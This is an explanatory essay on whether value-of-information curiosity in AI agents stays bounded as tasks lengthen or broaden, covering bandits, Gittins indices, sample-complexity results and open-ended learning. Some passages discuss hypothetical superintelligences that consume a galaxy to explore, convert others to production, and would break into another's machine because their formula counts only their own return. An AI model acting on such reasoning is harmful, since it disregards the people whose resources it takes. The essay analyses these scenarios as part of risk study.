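# Does Curiosity Tied to a Task Stay Bounded When the Task Is Long or Broad?

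## What would it mean for the value of information to be bounded?

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves the expected result. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in decision analysis, traces the idea to work that Schlaifer, Raiffa and Howard published between 1959 and 1967. Researchers in artificial intelligence later turned it into a rule that a learning machine should look for a fact only where it expects the fact to help with its task. The curiosity of a machine that follows this rule should end once its task needs no more knowledge. This is less certain for tasks that run for a very long time, touch many parts of the world, or consist in changing it. Such a task might require more knowledge for as long as it lasts, and then the machine's search would still be endless, but it would come from the machine's goal instead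 of a separate drive to learn.

An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses one action after another in an environment that it knows only in part. A reward is a number that scores each step, and the return is the total of the rewards. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a tutorial on what a learning agent needs to know, add up the rewards over a horizon of T steps, the horizon being the number of future steps that count:

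return = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Other authors let the steps run forever and scale down later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

An agent that does not yet know which actions bring the most reward has to divide its steps between exploration (acting to learn) and exploitation (acting on what it already knows). The textbook model, called a bandit, is a row of levers, or arms, with unknown payouts and too little time to pull them all. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes a good strategy as pulling some of the levers to learn how much they vary, then staying with one until time runs out.

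### Paying for knowledge, or only for its use

One way to make an agent explore is to pay it for exploring. The designer adds a curiosity bonus to the task's own reward, and Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the sum as

total reward = task reward + η × bonus

where η sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus may grow with the error in the agent's predictions, shrink with the number of earlier visits to a situation, or measure how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment (the information gain). None of these quantities depends on whether the task has any use for what the agent finds. Some of them also fail to fade as the environment becomes familiar, among them bonuses that pay for mere noise, and a bonus that persists can pull the trained agent away from the behaviour that the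 task alone would reward.

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) tested a learning program on a task with a hundred levers, exactly one of which gives a reward. They gave the program a bonus for the variety of its last ten pulls. It kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others, because variety kept earning the bonus, and it collected less real reward than it would have by staying on the rewarding lever. When they instead tied the bonus to the number of different levers the program had tried, which cannot exceed a hundred, the bonus ran out and the program settled on the rewarding lever.

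The alternative gives no separate reward for information. Ambrogioni (2021) writes in *Knowledge Is Reward* that curiosity "rewards information in itself", and proposes a method that instead values only the additional reward the information lets an agent collect. Lidayan and colleagues precisely define the value of what an agent has learned so far as the expected return of an ideal agent with that knowledge in a given situation, minus the expected return of the same agent in the same situation with only its initial beliefs. An evening of television may teach the agent many new facts, but their value is zero if none of them can help it get a higher return.

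Task-relative curiosity can be satisfied in this sense. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, built an exploring agent on Howard's idea and noted that once the agent is confident of its estimates, the value of further information is close to zero for every action. From then on, the agent takes the action it expects to be best.

Other designs for curiosity can also stop. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses for information gain go to zero as the agent becomes sure of how its environment works. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) lists "cessation when satisfied" among the properties of a curiosity modelled on biology, without deriving it from the task's return. But a bonus for information gain lasts until the agent has nothing left to learn about the environment, while task-relative value can run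 out sooner, once nothing the agent could still learn would change what it does or justify the effort of finding out. The gap between these two points is small in a room with two levers but can be very wide in a large environment, and the case for the task-relative design depends on that gap.

People also disagree about whether capable systems will work this way. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a superintelligence would most probably replace human-style curiosity with a plain calculation of the value of information, though it allows that language models may end up valuing some of their useful habits for their own sake. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the narrower point that an AI can act the way curiosity makes humans act without valuing curiosity for its own sake. One reader replied that powerful AIs will have curiosity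 drives by default, because such drives are an effective way to train them. That objection is about how systems are made, and it doesn't change how an agent without such a drive would calculate the value of information. Some training already works without a curiosity bonus. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on games such as twenty questions. The training favored the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over attempts that failed or took many more, so unnecessary questions counted against the model.

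### The value of perfect information

Suppose that an agent could learn all the facts it is unsure of, for free, before choosing what to do. The value of this perfect information is the expected return when the agent chooses its best action after learning the facts, minus the best expected return it can get without them:

value = E[ max over a of R(a, w) ] − max over a of E[ R(a, w) ]

Here w is the unknown facts, a is a plan of action, R(a, w) is the return of plan a if the facts are w, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything the agent thinks possible. The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. An agent that knows the facts can pick a different plan for each case instead of having to pick one plan for all cases.

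An agent has ten steps and chooses between two machines at each step. The first gives a reward of 0.6 every time, and the agent knows this. The second gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely.

| Plan | If the unknown machine pays 1 | If it pays 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the known machine throughout | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Play the unknown machine throughout | 10 | 0 | 5 |
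| Learn which it is, then play the better machine | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Without a test, the agent's best plan is to play the known machine, for a return of 6. A test that takes up no step raises the agent's average to 0.8 a step, or 8 in total, so the test is worth 8 − 6 = 2.

Dearden and colleagues reach the same figure by asking when the test result would change the agent's choice. Bad news about the unknown machine brings no gain, because the agent was going to play the other one anyway. Good news makes the agent switch and gain 10 − 6 = 4. The chance of good news is one half, so the test is worth 2. If the unknown machine paid either 0.5 or 0, the agent would still learn one bit from the test (the answer to one even-odds question), but the test would be worth nothing because the known machine is better in both cases. A bonus for information gain would be the same for either test.

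An agent should give up at most 2 units of return for the test. Decision analysts call this limit the buying price, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that no other inquiry into the same uncertainty can be worth more. A tip that is right three times in four is worth 0.75. After a favourable tip, the unknown machine's expected return is 7.5, and after an unfavourable one the agent stays with its 6, so the average is 6.75. A tip that is right only six times in ten is worth nothing, because even a favourable one raises the unknown machine's expected return only to 6.

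The agent can also learn how good the unknown machine is by playing it once. That step brings 0.5 on average, and the nine remaining steps average 0.8 each, for a total of 7.7. This is 1.7 more than the safe plan brings, but 0.3 less than the agent would average if it knew from the start how good the machine was.

### Four senses of "bounded"

Someone who calls this kind of curiosity bounded may have any of four things in mind:

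- A ceiling on the total value: all the information that the agent could ever gather would raise its expected return by no more than a fixed amount.
- Satiation: after a finite amount of learning, no available piece of information is worth its cost to the agent.
- A limit on which facts matter: only a restricted part of what is true of the environment could make a difference to what the agent should do.
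- A limit on means: there are things the agent will not do to get information, however useful the information would be.

Only the ceiling follows from the formula. On average, an agent with full knowledge collects at least as much as one that still has to learn, so inquiry can add at most the difference between the best expected return under full knowledge and the best expected return on present beliefs. That difference is finite wherever the return has a finite maximum. For the two machines it is 2. Ambrogioni derives a slightly looser ceiling by using as the baseline an agent that guesses which environment it is in and commits to the guess. In the two-machine example, that agent would play the unknown machine half the time and average 5.5, so the ceiling is 2.5.

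Even when the total value of information has a ceiling, an agent may never stop gathering it. For example, a factory might have an endless list of faults, where finding the first raises the return by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8 and so on. If each inspection costs half of what it brings, every inspection is worth making and the agent never finishes, even though all the inspections together can never add more than 1. In practice, a minimum cost prevents this. If no inspection costs less than 0.01, the agent stops after the sixth, because the seventh would bring only 1/128. More generally, an agent that spends no more on information than it expects to gain from it cannot, on average, make more purchases than the ceiling divided by the minimum cost.

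The total reward from a curiosity bonus can lack even an upper limit. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse a bonus that gives a reward of 1/√(N+1) for an observation the agent has already met N times. The reward for any one observation shrinks toward zero with repetition, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit. In the environment they study, the total is infinite whatever the agent does.

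Satiation is compatible with an arbitrarily high ceiling. If all the payouts of the two machines were multiplied by a million, the test would be worth two million, but a single pull would still reveal everything the agent needs to know. Satiation also doesn't require the agent to know much. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten a neighbouring bush is better, and the caterpillar can find out only by giving up some reward to crawl over. If its discount factor is low enough, the ideal policy is to eat where it is and never look. The caterpillar is then satiated despite having learned nothing about the bush, because no information is worth the reward it would have to give up.

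Lu and colleagues treat information as a "means to maximizing reward" and point out that identifying a complex environment completely can take infinitely many bits. They therefore give the agent a learning target, a limited part of the environment to learn, and a suitable target takes only finitely many bits. One of their examples is a set of coins with unknown biases. Suppose there are 1,024 coins and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each head. Writing down every bias exactly would take infinitely many digits, but naming the best coin takes at most ten bits. Someone has to choose the target, however, and a designer who does not know the environment may choose badly. In Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, the agent works out its own target by weighing the information it would need against the performance it would lose by settling for less.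 Sorting facts by their use also takes effort. Lidayan and Acerbi (2025), in *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering*, observe that most available information in realistic settings has no use, so a good decision-maker has to estimate what each source is worth.

A few relevant facts can keep an agent busy forever if they keep changing. A sailor may need to know only the wind, but needs to check it again every morning. An agent can also need many facts and still finish learning them. If an examiner may ask about anything in an encyclopedia, every entry matters to the student, but the student is done after the last page.

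Of the four limits, the limit on means is the hardest to derive from the mathematics. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It spends a million years and one entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe. When the expected gain from a better recipe becomes negligible, it stops experimenting for good and turns the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it found. The story assumes that the agent's taste is stable once learned and that repetition never bores it. Under those assumptions, its curiosity is satiable in the strictest sense, even though satisfying it uses up a galaxy.

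This is because the formula counts only what lowers the agent's own return. In the example of the two machines, the agent will give up as much as 2 units of return to run the test. If the test means breaking open someone else's machine, the formula leaves out the owner's loss unless the designer included it in the reward. The ceiling of 2 therefore limits what the agent will sacrifice, but not what it will do to others. Conversely, an agent that earns a lasting bonus for novelty but can only read inside a closed archive never stops seeking knowledge, though it can do very little to get it.

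## Does a longer horizon by itself keep an agent exploring?

The agent with the two machines had ten steps, and a free test of the unknown machine was worth 2 units of return to it. Suppose that it has T steps instead. Playing the known machine throughout then brings 0.6T, while an agent that has seen the test result averages 0.8T, so

value of the test = 0.8T − 0.6T = 0.2T

At 1,000 steps the test is worth 200, and at a million steps it is worth 200,000. Its value grows without limit as the horizon gets longer, but the agent needs to learn only one bit at any horizon, and one test supplies it. Once the agent has the result, it has no further use for information about the machines, even if a million steps remain.

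The loss from learning by playing does not grow either. With ten steps, the agent that learned the answer by playing the unknown machine one time fell 0.3 short of an agent that knew it from the start. The whole shortfall comes from the first step, so it is still 0.3 with ten million steps.

A longer horizon does affect whether exploring is worthwhile. With one step left, the agent should play the known machine, because it has no later step in which to use what it learns. With two steps left, it should try the unknown machine first, which yields 1.3 on average, against 1.2 from playing the known machine twice. If the unknown machine has only one chance in a hundred of being good, trying it gives up 0.59 on average and gains an average of 0.004 for each later step, so it is worthwhile only if at least 148 steps follow. At one chance in a million, about 1.5 million steps must follow. An agent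 with a very long horizon will therefore try many unpromising machines that an agent with a short horizon would ignore. But it tries each of these machines only once, and if their number is fixed, it eventually runs out of them.

Most options are noisier than this, so one trial does not show how good they are. Suppose each further trial halves the chance that the agent is wrong about which of two machines is better. A mistake loses the agent the same amount of reward at every remaining step, so an agent with a thousand times as many steps should make a mistake about a thousand times less likely. Ten more trials are enough, because ten halvings divide the chance by 1,024. The amount of learning now grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

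In some cases the total loss stops growing even with noise. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who quotes a price to one customer after another and sees only whether each one buys. The seller knows that demand follows one of two curves, but not which. If the seller always avoids prices at which the two curves predict nearly the same sales, the seller's beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast. Under two pricing rules that do this, the expected total loss compared with a seller who knows the true curve stays below a constant, however many customers come.

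### Settling on one option, and sometimes on the wrong one

An agent that runs forever can also stop exploring for good. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) explain why in *Exploration Unbound*, using the example of a student who guesses digits of π. Each day the student names as many digits as they like. The teacher rewards a correct sequence and penalizes a wrong one, and both amounts increase with the length of the sequence. Suppose that one day the student's best choice is to repeat digits they already know. Doing so teaches them nothing, so the same choice is best the next day and every day after.

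The argument applies to discounted returns and assumes that rewards have an upper limit. If longer sequences can bring ever larger rewards, exploring may never stop being worthwhile. Arumugam and colleagues note that when rewards are limited, some optimal policy eventually exploits with certainty, even if the agent has infinitely many options. In 1992, Banks and Sundaram extended the standard solution of the bandit problem to infinitely many arms, also assuming that expected rewards have a common limit.

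The option the agent repeats may not be the best one. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a shop's choice of price as a bandit, with each price as an arm. According to Harrison and colleagues, Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal discounted policy is generally not certain to eventually learn everything about demand. Economists call this incomplete learning. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, found it in a more general model and traced it to the discounting of future rewards.

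In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller can get stuck at the wrong price. The chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. Both formulas give one half at a price of 1, so a seller who keeps charging 1 never learns which formula is right, however many customers come. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. By staying at 1, the seller loses about 8 percent of the attainable revenue in the first case and 6 percent in the second.

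A short-sighted seller, who always charges the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer, can drift to a price at which sales don't reveal which of two demand curves is right, and stay there. McLennan showed in 1984 that, for some pairs of demand curves, this can happen even to a seller who follows the optimal policy. Harrison and colleagues stress that discounting is crucial to McLennan's result. A price experiment costs revenue now, and when later revenue counts for less and less, the total gain from knowing the right curve is finite and may not cover that cost. The seller can therefore stop experimenting before learning which curve is right, even though knowing it would raise profits from every later customer.

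### How much an untried option is worth

The standard solution of the bandit problem puts a number on an agent's willingness to explore. Imagine that an agent can either play an uncertain arm, with the freedom to quit whenever it likes, or take a fixed payment at every step. The Gittins index of the arm, named after the statistician John Gittins, is the payment at which the agent is indifferent between the two. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives an equivalent definition as a ratio:

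index = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward until stopping ÷ expected discounted time until stopping)

Gittins proved that an agent maximises its expected discounted return by always playing the arm with the highest index, if the arms are independent and each arm changes only when played. The agent can therefore do a separate calculation for each arm instead of solving a problem about all the arms at once.

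Suppose an agent has never tried an arm that pays 1 or 0, and considers every probability of a 1 equally likely. The arm's average payoff on the first play is 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, its index in Weber's table is 0.7029, so the agent should choose it over an arm that always pays 0.7. At 0.99, the index rises to about 0.87. As the discount factor approaches 1, the index approaches 1, the arm's highest possible payoff.

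An arm's index exceeds its average payoff by what the agent gains, per step, from being able to learn about the arm and act on the results. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) reports that among arms with the same average record, the index is lower for those with more observations, and that after enough observations the average is a good approximation to the index. Weber's table contains a case where the gain from learning decides the choice. An arm with one success in three plays has an index of 0.5163, and an arm with five successes in eleven plays has 0.5156. The agent should play the first arm next, despite its worse record, because it knows less about that arm.

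The index also shows how an agent can abandon a good option. Suppose the agent must choose between the untried arm and a known machine that pays 0.6 every time. At a discount factor of 0.9, the untried arm has an index of 0.7029, so the agent plays it first. If that play fails, the index falls to 0.5001 and the agent switches to the known machine. It never returns, because playing the known machine gives it no information about the other arm. After only one failure, there is still a 16 percent chance (0.4²) that the abandoned arm pays more than 0.6 on average.

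At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gives up on an arm only after two failures in a row. By then the chance that it is giving up the better arm has dropped to 0.4³, or about 6 percent. *Lecture 5* (Goodman, 2009) gives a rule of thumb that an agent planning for T periods has a discount factor of roughly 1 − 1/T, so 0.9 corresponds to about ten periods and 0.99 to about a hundred. In this example, an agent with a horizon ten times as long tries a failing arm one more time before giving up on it.

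The number of untried options can matter more than the horizon. Goodman describes a casino with one arm that almost certainly pays half the time and many others that each have a short, poor record. Each of these looks worse than the first, but if there are enough of them, at least one is very likely to be much better. At a discount factor of 0.999, the best strategy spends some time looking for it. Having many such options gives an agent more to explore, but exploring them is worthwhile only because the discount factor is high.

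### Do longer tasks take more learning?

In most long tasks, unlike in a bandit, a choice made now affects which options are available later. A wrong turn early in a maze, for example, affects the choices that follow. This makes it plausible that longer tasks take more learning. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal considered an agent that repeats a task in episodes of H steps, in an environment with a fixed number of situations (states) and actions. To compare long and short tasks fairly, they limited the total reward of an episode to 1 whatever its length. They asked how many episodes the agent needs to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Every method known at the time needed a number of episodes that grew at least in proportion to H, and they conjectured that some growth of this kind was unavoidable.

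Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, disproved the conjecture. The number of episodes their method needs grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. If episodes lengthen from 1,000 steps to a million, the logarithm doubles, and the upper bound on the number of episodes needed rises at most eightfold.

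The proof has two main ideas. First, a set of policies much smaller than the full set always contains one that is nearly the best, and the number of episodes depends only on the logarithm of the smaller set's size. Second, the agent can use its records from one policy to evaluate another. If it has often taken a certain action in a certain state, it can reuse those results to simulate any other policy that takes the same action there. It needs new episodes only for policies that often lead to state-action pairs for which it has too few records.

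*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) removes the remaining logarithm with a method whose number of episodes does not depend on H. With the same number of episodes, the agent can estimate the return of every possible policy to within ε, including policies it will never use. However, the number of episodes grows very steeply with the number of states, which appears as an exponent in the guarantee.

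The newest result concerns regret, meaning the total reward that an agent loses, compared with the best policy, while it learns. For S states, A actions and K episodes, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, prove a limit of

regret ≤ √(SAK) + S⁸A³

up to constants and logarithms of S, A and K. The horizon does not appear. For large K the first term dominates, and no method can improve on it by more than such factors. The second term is a fixed cost, but a large one. With ten states and two actions it comes to 800 million, and since no episode can lose more than 1, the guarantee says nothing useful until the agent has run hundreds of millions of episodes. These are worst-case guarantees, and an agent may do much better in an ordinary environment.

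Longer episodes contain more steps, so a constant number of episodes still means more observation in total. Li and colleagues point out that any method needs a number of individual observations at least proportional to H. But the theorems show that the number of complete runs an agent needs does not keep growing merely because each run is longer.

The standard of success matters as much. Because an episode's total reward cannot exceed 1, ε is a share of the largest possible return, and an agent that accepts a loss of 1 percent can stop after the same number of episodes at every horizon. Suppose instead that each step can bring a reward of up to 1 and that the agent will accept a loss of only one unit over the whole task. The agent then needs ε = 1/H. Since the known minimum number of episodes is proportional to SA/ε², that minimum grows with the square of the horizon in the worst case, and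 the agent has a reason to keep refining its policy as its tasks get longer.

### A smaller share of a longer time

The square root in Zhou and colleagues' result reflects a general feature of learning from noisy rewards. An agent needs on the order of 1/d² trials to tell apart two options whose average payoffs differ by d. Each trial of the worse option loses d, so the agent loses about 1/d in finding the better one. If it ignores the difference for T steps, it loses up to dT. The two losses are equal when d is 1/√T, and both are then about √T. This is the hardest case for the agent, because it can detect a larger difference with less loss and can ignore a smaller one with less loss. Differences down to about 0.001 are worth investigating over a million steps, and differences down to about a millionth are worth investigating over a trillion.

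If each wasted step loses one unit of reward, a total loss of √T equals the loss from a learning phase of √T wasted steps. The table compares a learning phase of this length with one that grows as the logarithm of the horizon T.

| Horizon T | Phase of log₂ T steps | Phase of √T steps | √T as a share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 40 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

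With a horizon of a million steps, the exploration phase lasts 1,000 steps, or 0.1% of the total. With a horizon of a trillion, it lasts a million steps, or 0.0001%. An agent that runs forever without discounting explores less and less often but never stops, so its total number of exploration steps is infinite. The discounted agent from the previous sections eventually stops exploring for good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a very long-lived mind need not share the human dislike of repetition, because the share of its resources that goes to exploring can shrink over time. He was answering the view that any rational agent will sometimes get bored with exploiting and go exploring, since it too has to balance the two. He replied that boredom is only one way of exploring. People now value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, but a machine that wants only paperclips would first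 put a large part of its resources into searching for better ways to make them. As improvements became harder to find, it would spend less on the search and more on production, always using the best method it had found so far.

The later cheesecake story has the same structure, except that the agent explores recipes until it has used up one galaxy out of a billion, then switches to production all at once. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the worry that such an agent would stagnate technologically by saying that, while using up that galaxy, it would already have explored every technology with the slightest chance of helping. Both versions of the argument depend on diminishing returns, because the agent would have no reason to switch if each discovery made the next one more valuable.

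An agent that uses up one galaxy in a billion to explore takes a tiny share of the total, but it still harms anyone who lives in that galaxy, and it explores a great deal by any ordinary measure. Tim Tyler, a critic of Yudkowsky's argument, objects that it makes little sense to picture an agent exploring first and then moving on to tedious exploiting. An agent that aims to spread through a galaxy has to learn how, and the experiments take a very long time because they are as large as the task.

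The example of the two machines shows why a long horizon can justify experiments of this size. Suppose the test of the unknown machine takes n steps, during which the agent earns nothing. The agent should run the test if 0.8(T − n) is more than 0.6T, which is true for any n below T/4. With ten steps in total, the agent will accept a test that takes two. With a trillion, it will accept one that takes almost 250 billion if no quicker test is available. Discounting greatly reduces how long the agent will wait for the result. At a discount factor of 0.99 it will wait at most 28 steps, and at 0.9 at most two, even with an infinite horizon.

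Tyler's objection is therefore strong as a point about how long exploration can last. During the experiment, an observer couldn't easily tell this agent from one that seeks knowledge for its own sake. But the objection doesn't show that the exploration is endless. Endless exploration would require new experiments that remained worth running, and a longer horizon doesn't supply them in an environment with a fixed number of things to find out.

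### Do people explore more when they have more time?

Psychologists have tested whether people respond to the horizon as the theory recommends. In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) had 163 adults aged 18 to 30 play 160 short games online, adapted from a task that Wilson and colleagues published in 2014. In each game, participants picked apples from two trees and tried to get the largest ones. The game set the first four picks, three from one tree and one from the other, so participants knew less about the second tree. They then had either one or four free choices, and the number of monkeys on the screen showed how many remained.

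A participant with only one free choice can't use what they learn from it later, so they should pick the tree that seems better. With four free choices, picking the less familiar tree first can improve the other three choices. Participants did choose the less familiar tree more often on their first free pick when they had four choices (p < 0.001), which supports the prediction that people explore more at the start of a longer task. The longest game had only four free choices, so this result can't show whether they would ever stop exploring.

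Another part of the experiment separated the length of the game from the usefulness of exploring. In half of the games, participants also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree. They received the same information whichever tree they picked, so a longer game gave them no reason to favour the less familiar one. They still favoured it more in the longer games (p = 0.003), and the effect of the horizon did not differ significantly between these games and the ordinary ones (p = 0.072).

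Nussenbaum and Daw suggest that people may take their own limits as learners into account. On average, an apple that participants had only seen influenced their later choices 77 percent as much as one they had picked. For someone who learns better from their own picks, picking from the less familiar tree still has some value. In line with this, the participants who learned most from the apples they had only seen reduced their exploration most when the game showed them both. But the result has other possible explanations. People may take more risks when they know further chances are coming, or they may use the length of the game as a rough cue for how much to explore, without working out what the information is worth.

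In a series of studies, Dahmani, Amir and Gopnik (2025) found in *Beyond Rewards* that children, like adults, consider both the time horizon and the value of the information when they decide whether to explore. American children aged three to eight explore uncertain options at very high rates, even when they lose rewards by doing so and even when the experimenter has told them to collect as many as they can.

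## When does useful information never run out?

A longer horizon gives an agent more time to use what it learns, but doesn't increase how much there is to learn. An agent exploring for reward alone would need an environment that always has something else worth learning to keep exploring forever. Two papers construct such environments, and neither gives the agent a curiosity bonus.

### Always one more digit

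The guessing game of Arumugam and colleagues, in which a teacher pays a student for naming digits of π, has a formal version with an unknown sequence of positive whole numbers in place of π. In each position the student gives a 1 a probability of 1/4, a 2 a probability of 3/16, and so on, with each number three quarters as likely as the one before it. A student who guesses upward from 1 is therefore right with probability 1/4 on every attempt and needs four attempts per position on average. With one choice of the game's constants (α = 2 and τ = 4), the payments are

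correct sequence of k digits: +2ᵏ

wrong sequence of k digits: −2ᵏ⁻¹

and naming no digits at all pays 1.

A student who knows three digits can earn 8 every day by repeating them. Trying for the fourth earns 16 with probability 1/4 and loses 8 otherwise, an average loss of 2. A student who tries for a new digit every day therefore loses money on average, and the losses double with each digit found. Arumugam and colleagues prove that always exploring is never optimal.

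They also prove that it is never optimal to stop exploring. Finding the fourth digit takes an average of three wrong guesses, which lose 24 in total, and one right guess, which earns 16. The student therefore loses 8 over the four days, when repeating the known digits would have earned 32. This leaves the student 40 behind, but the fourth digit earns 8 more every day from then on, so the student catches up after five days. For the fifth digit, all of these amounts double, so catching up also takes five days. The same is true at every length, so if one more digit is worth finding now, the digit after that will be too.

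A student who discounts future rewards must be patient enough to keep looking. At a discount factor of 0.9, repeating three digits forever is worth 80, while finding the fourth first and then repeating all four is worth about 105. At 0.8, the same plans are worth 40 and 35, so the student should stop looking at once, even though the possible rewards have no limit. The plans break even at 5/6. For these payments, the paper's formal example assumes a slightly higher discount factor, above 8/9.

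A patient student has no best plan. Stopping one digit later is always better, but never stopping brings only losses. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) study the same structure in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In one of their examples, God offers a man in Purgatory two later days in Heaven for one day in Hell. God repeats the offer every evening, and the man always accepts because each deal is good, so he spends eternity in Hell. One way out is to insist that rational agents have an upper limit on their utility, but they treat this as a last resort. They argue instead that a perfectly rational agent can avoid such losses by making a binding commitment. The student could commit to stopping after 100 digits and do very well, even though 101 would have been better.

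Arumugam and colleagues consider a student who mixes the two activities. Because a day of repetition leaves the student's knowledge unchanged, the student can mix them only by randomizing, exploiting with some probability and exploring otherwise. Their theorem is that for any finite horizon, some such mixture is at least as good as every other policy. But the proof compares the mixture with only a few simple families of policies, and the student could clearly improve on it by not exploring on the last day.

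For very long horizons, they conjecture that the share of exploitation approaches (α + 1)/(α + τ), which is one half here. At that rate, the student names each correct sequence three times on average, including the day of its discovery, and these three rewards exactly offset the three wrong guesses needed to find the next digit. The student would explore half the time forever. In the bandits with a fixed set of options, by contrast, the share of exploration shrank as the horizon grew.

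The game depends on payments that keep doubling. At 266 digits, the student would earn more dollars a day than there are atoms in the observable universe, by the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰.

Even a fairly patient agent may stop exploring when the possible rewards are unlimited. *Forward-looking Experimentation of Correlated Alternatives* (Wong, 2025) analyses a decision maker who moves along an endless line of options, such as a firm that tries larger and larger sizes. The payoffs along the line follow a random walk, so neighbouring options have similar payoffs, and unless the walk tends downward, payoffs can rise without limit. The optimal strategy is to keep moving until the current option is a certain amount worse than the best one so far, then return to the best one and stay there. This random walk eventually falls that far below its peak, so the exploration ends. The firm stops because the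 options just beyond a bad one are probably bad as well. The student does not have this problem, because a wrong guess at the fourth digit does not affect the first three.

### How much information does a reward require?

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, define open-ended learning by how much information an agent needs. Earlier definitions of open-endedness took an observer's point of view. According to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), a system is open-ended for an observer if its products are both novel, meaning they keep bringing something new, and learnable, meaning that seeing more of them makes later ones easier to predict. Flicking through television channels is novel but not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Zhu and Van Roy object that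 an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at what it does.

They count only information that an agent needs in order to earn more. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; A) is the mutual information between those facts and the action, which measures how much the action depends on the facts. In the earlier example of two machines, the agent needs no information to get an expected reward of 0.6 per step, because it can play the known machine whatever the facts are. It needs one bit to get 0.8, because it has to play a different machine in each of the two cases.

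As an agent improves, it earns rewards with higher bit-equivalents. Zhu and Van Roy average the bit-equivalents of an agent's expected rewards over the first T steps, and call the environment open-ended if at least one agent can make this average grow in proportion to T or faster. They show that none of the standard bandits is open-ended.

| Environment | Can an agent gain information at a steady rate? | Why the environment is not open-ended |
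|---|---|---|
| Finitely many arms, bell-curve (Gaussian) noise | No | Total information grows only with the logarithm of time |
| Finitely many arms, other noise or none | Sometimes | Naming an arm takes a limited number of bits |
| Payoffs set by d unknown weights, Gaussian noise | No | Total information grows with d times the logarithm of time |
| Payoffs that vary smoothly between neighbouring options (a Gaussian process) | No | The details still to be learned matter less and less |
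| Infinitely many independent arms, all alike at the start | Yes | After T steps, naming the best arm tried takes at most log₂ T bits |

The second row shows most clearly how the bit-equivalent differs from information gain. If 1,024 machines each pay a fixed amount between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals one machine's payoff to infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. But as with the 1,024 coins, ten bits are enough to name the best machine. In general, no reward can have a bit-equivalent above log₂ |A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

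With infinitely many independent arms, the agent can always find new ones to try, and every trial is informative. But an agent that has run for a million steps has tried at most a million arms, and twenty bits are enough to identify any one of them. Zhu and Van Roy suspect that the independence of the arms is what matters here, since learning about one arm gives the agent no information about the others.

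The limit for finite sets of actions also applies to a language model answering a given prompt, provided its answers have a maximum length. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that a model might always be able to find a better answer, because user satisfaction may have no upper limit. But if answers can have at most 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, identifying the best one takes at most about 16,600 bits, so the search is not open-ended by Zhu and Van Roy's definition. In practice, a model could still keep improving its answer for as long as it ran, because there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers.

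### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy construct an open-ended environment that they call the insatiable linear bandit, which is like an endless row of switches. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of switches, and its reward is the sum of their values plus noise. The values are fixed but unknown. The agent's initial belief about each value is a bell curve with mean −1 and variance 1, so an untried switch loses one unit on average, but about 16 percent of switches have a positive value and are worth leaving on.

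An agent that knows a switch's value will use the switch only if the value is positive. On average this adds

E[max(value, 0)] ≈ 0.083

to the reward of every step. An agent that knows a hundred switches earns about 8.3 a step, and one that knows a thousand earns about 83. The row never runs out, and each switch is as promising as the one before.

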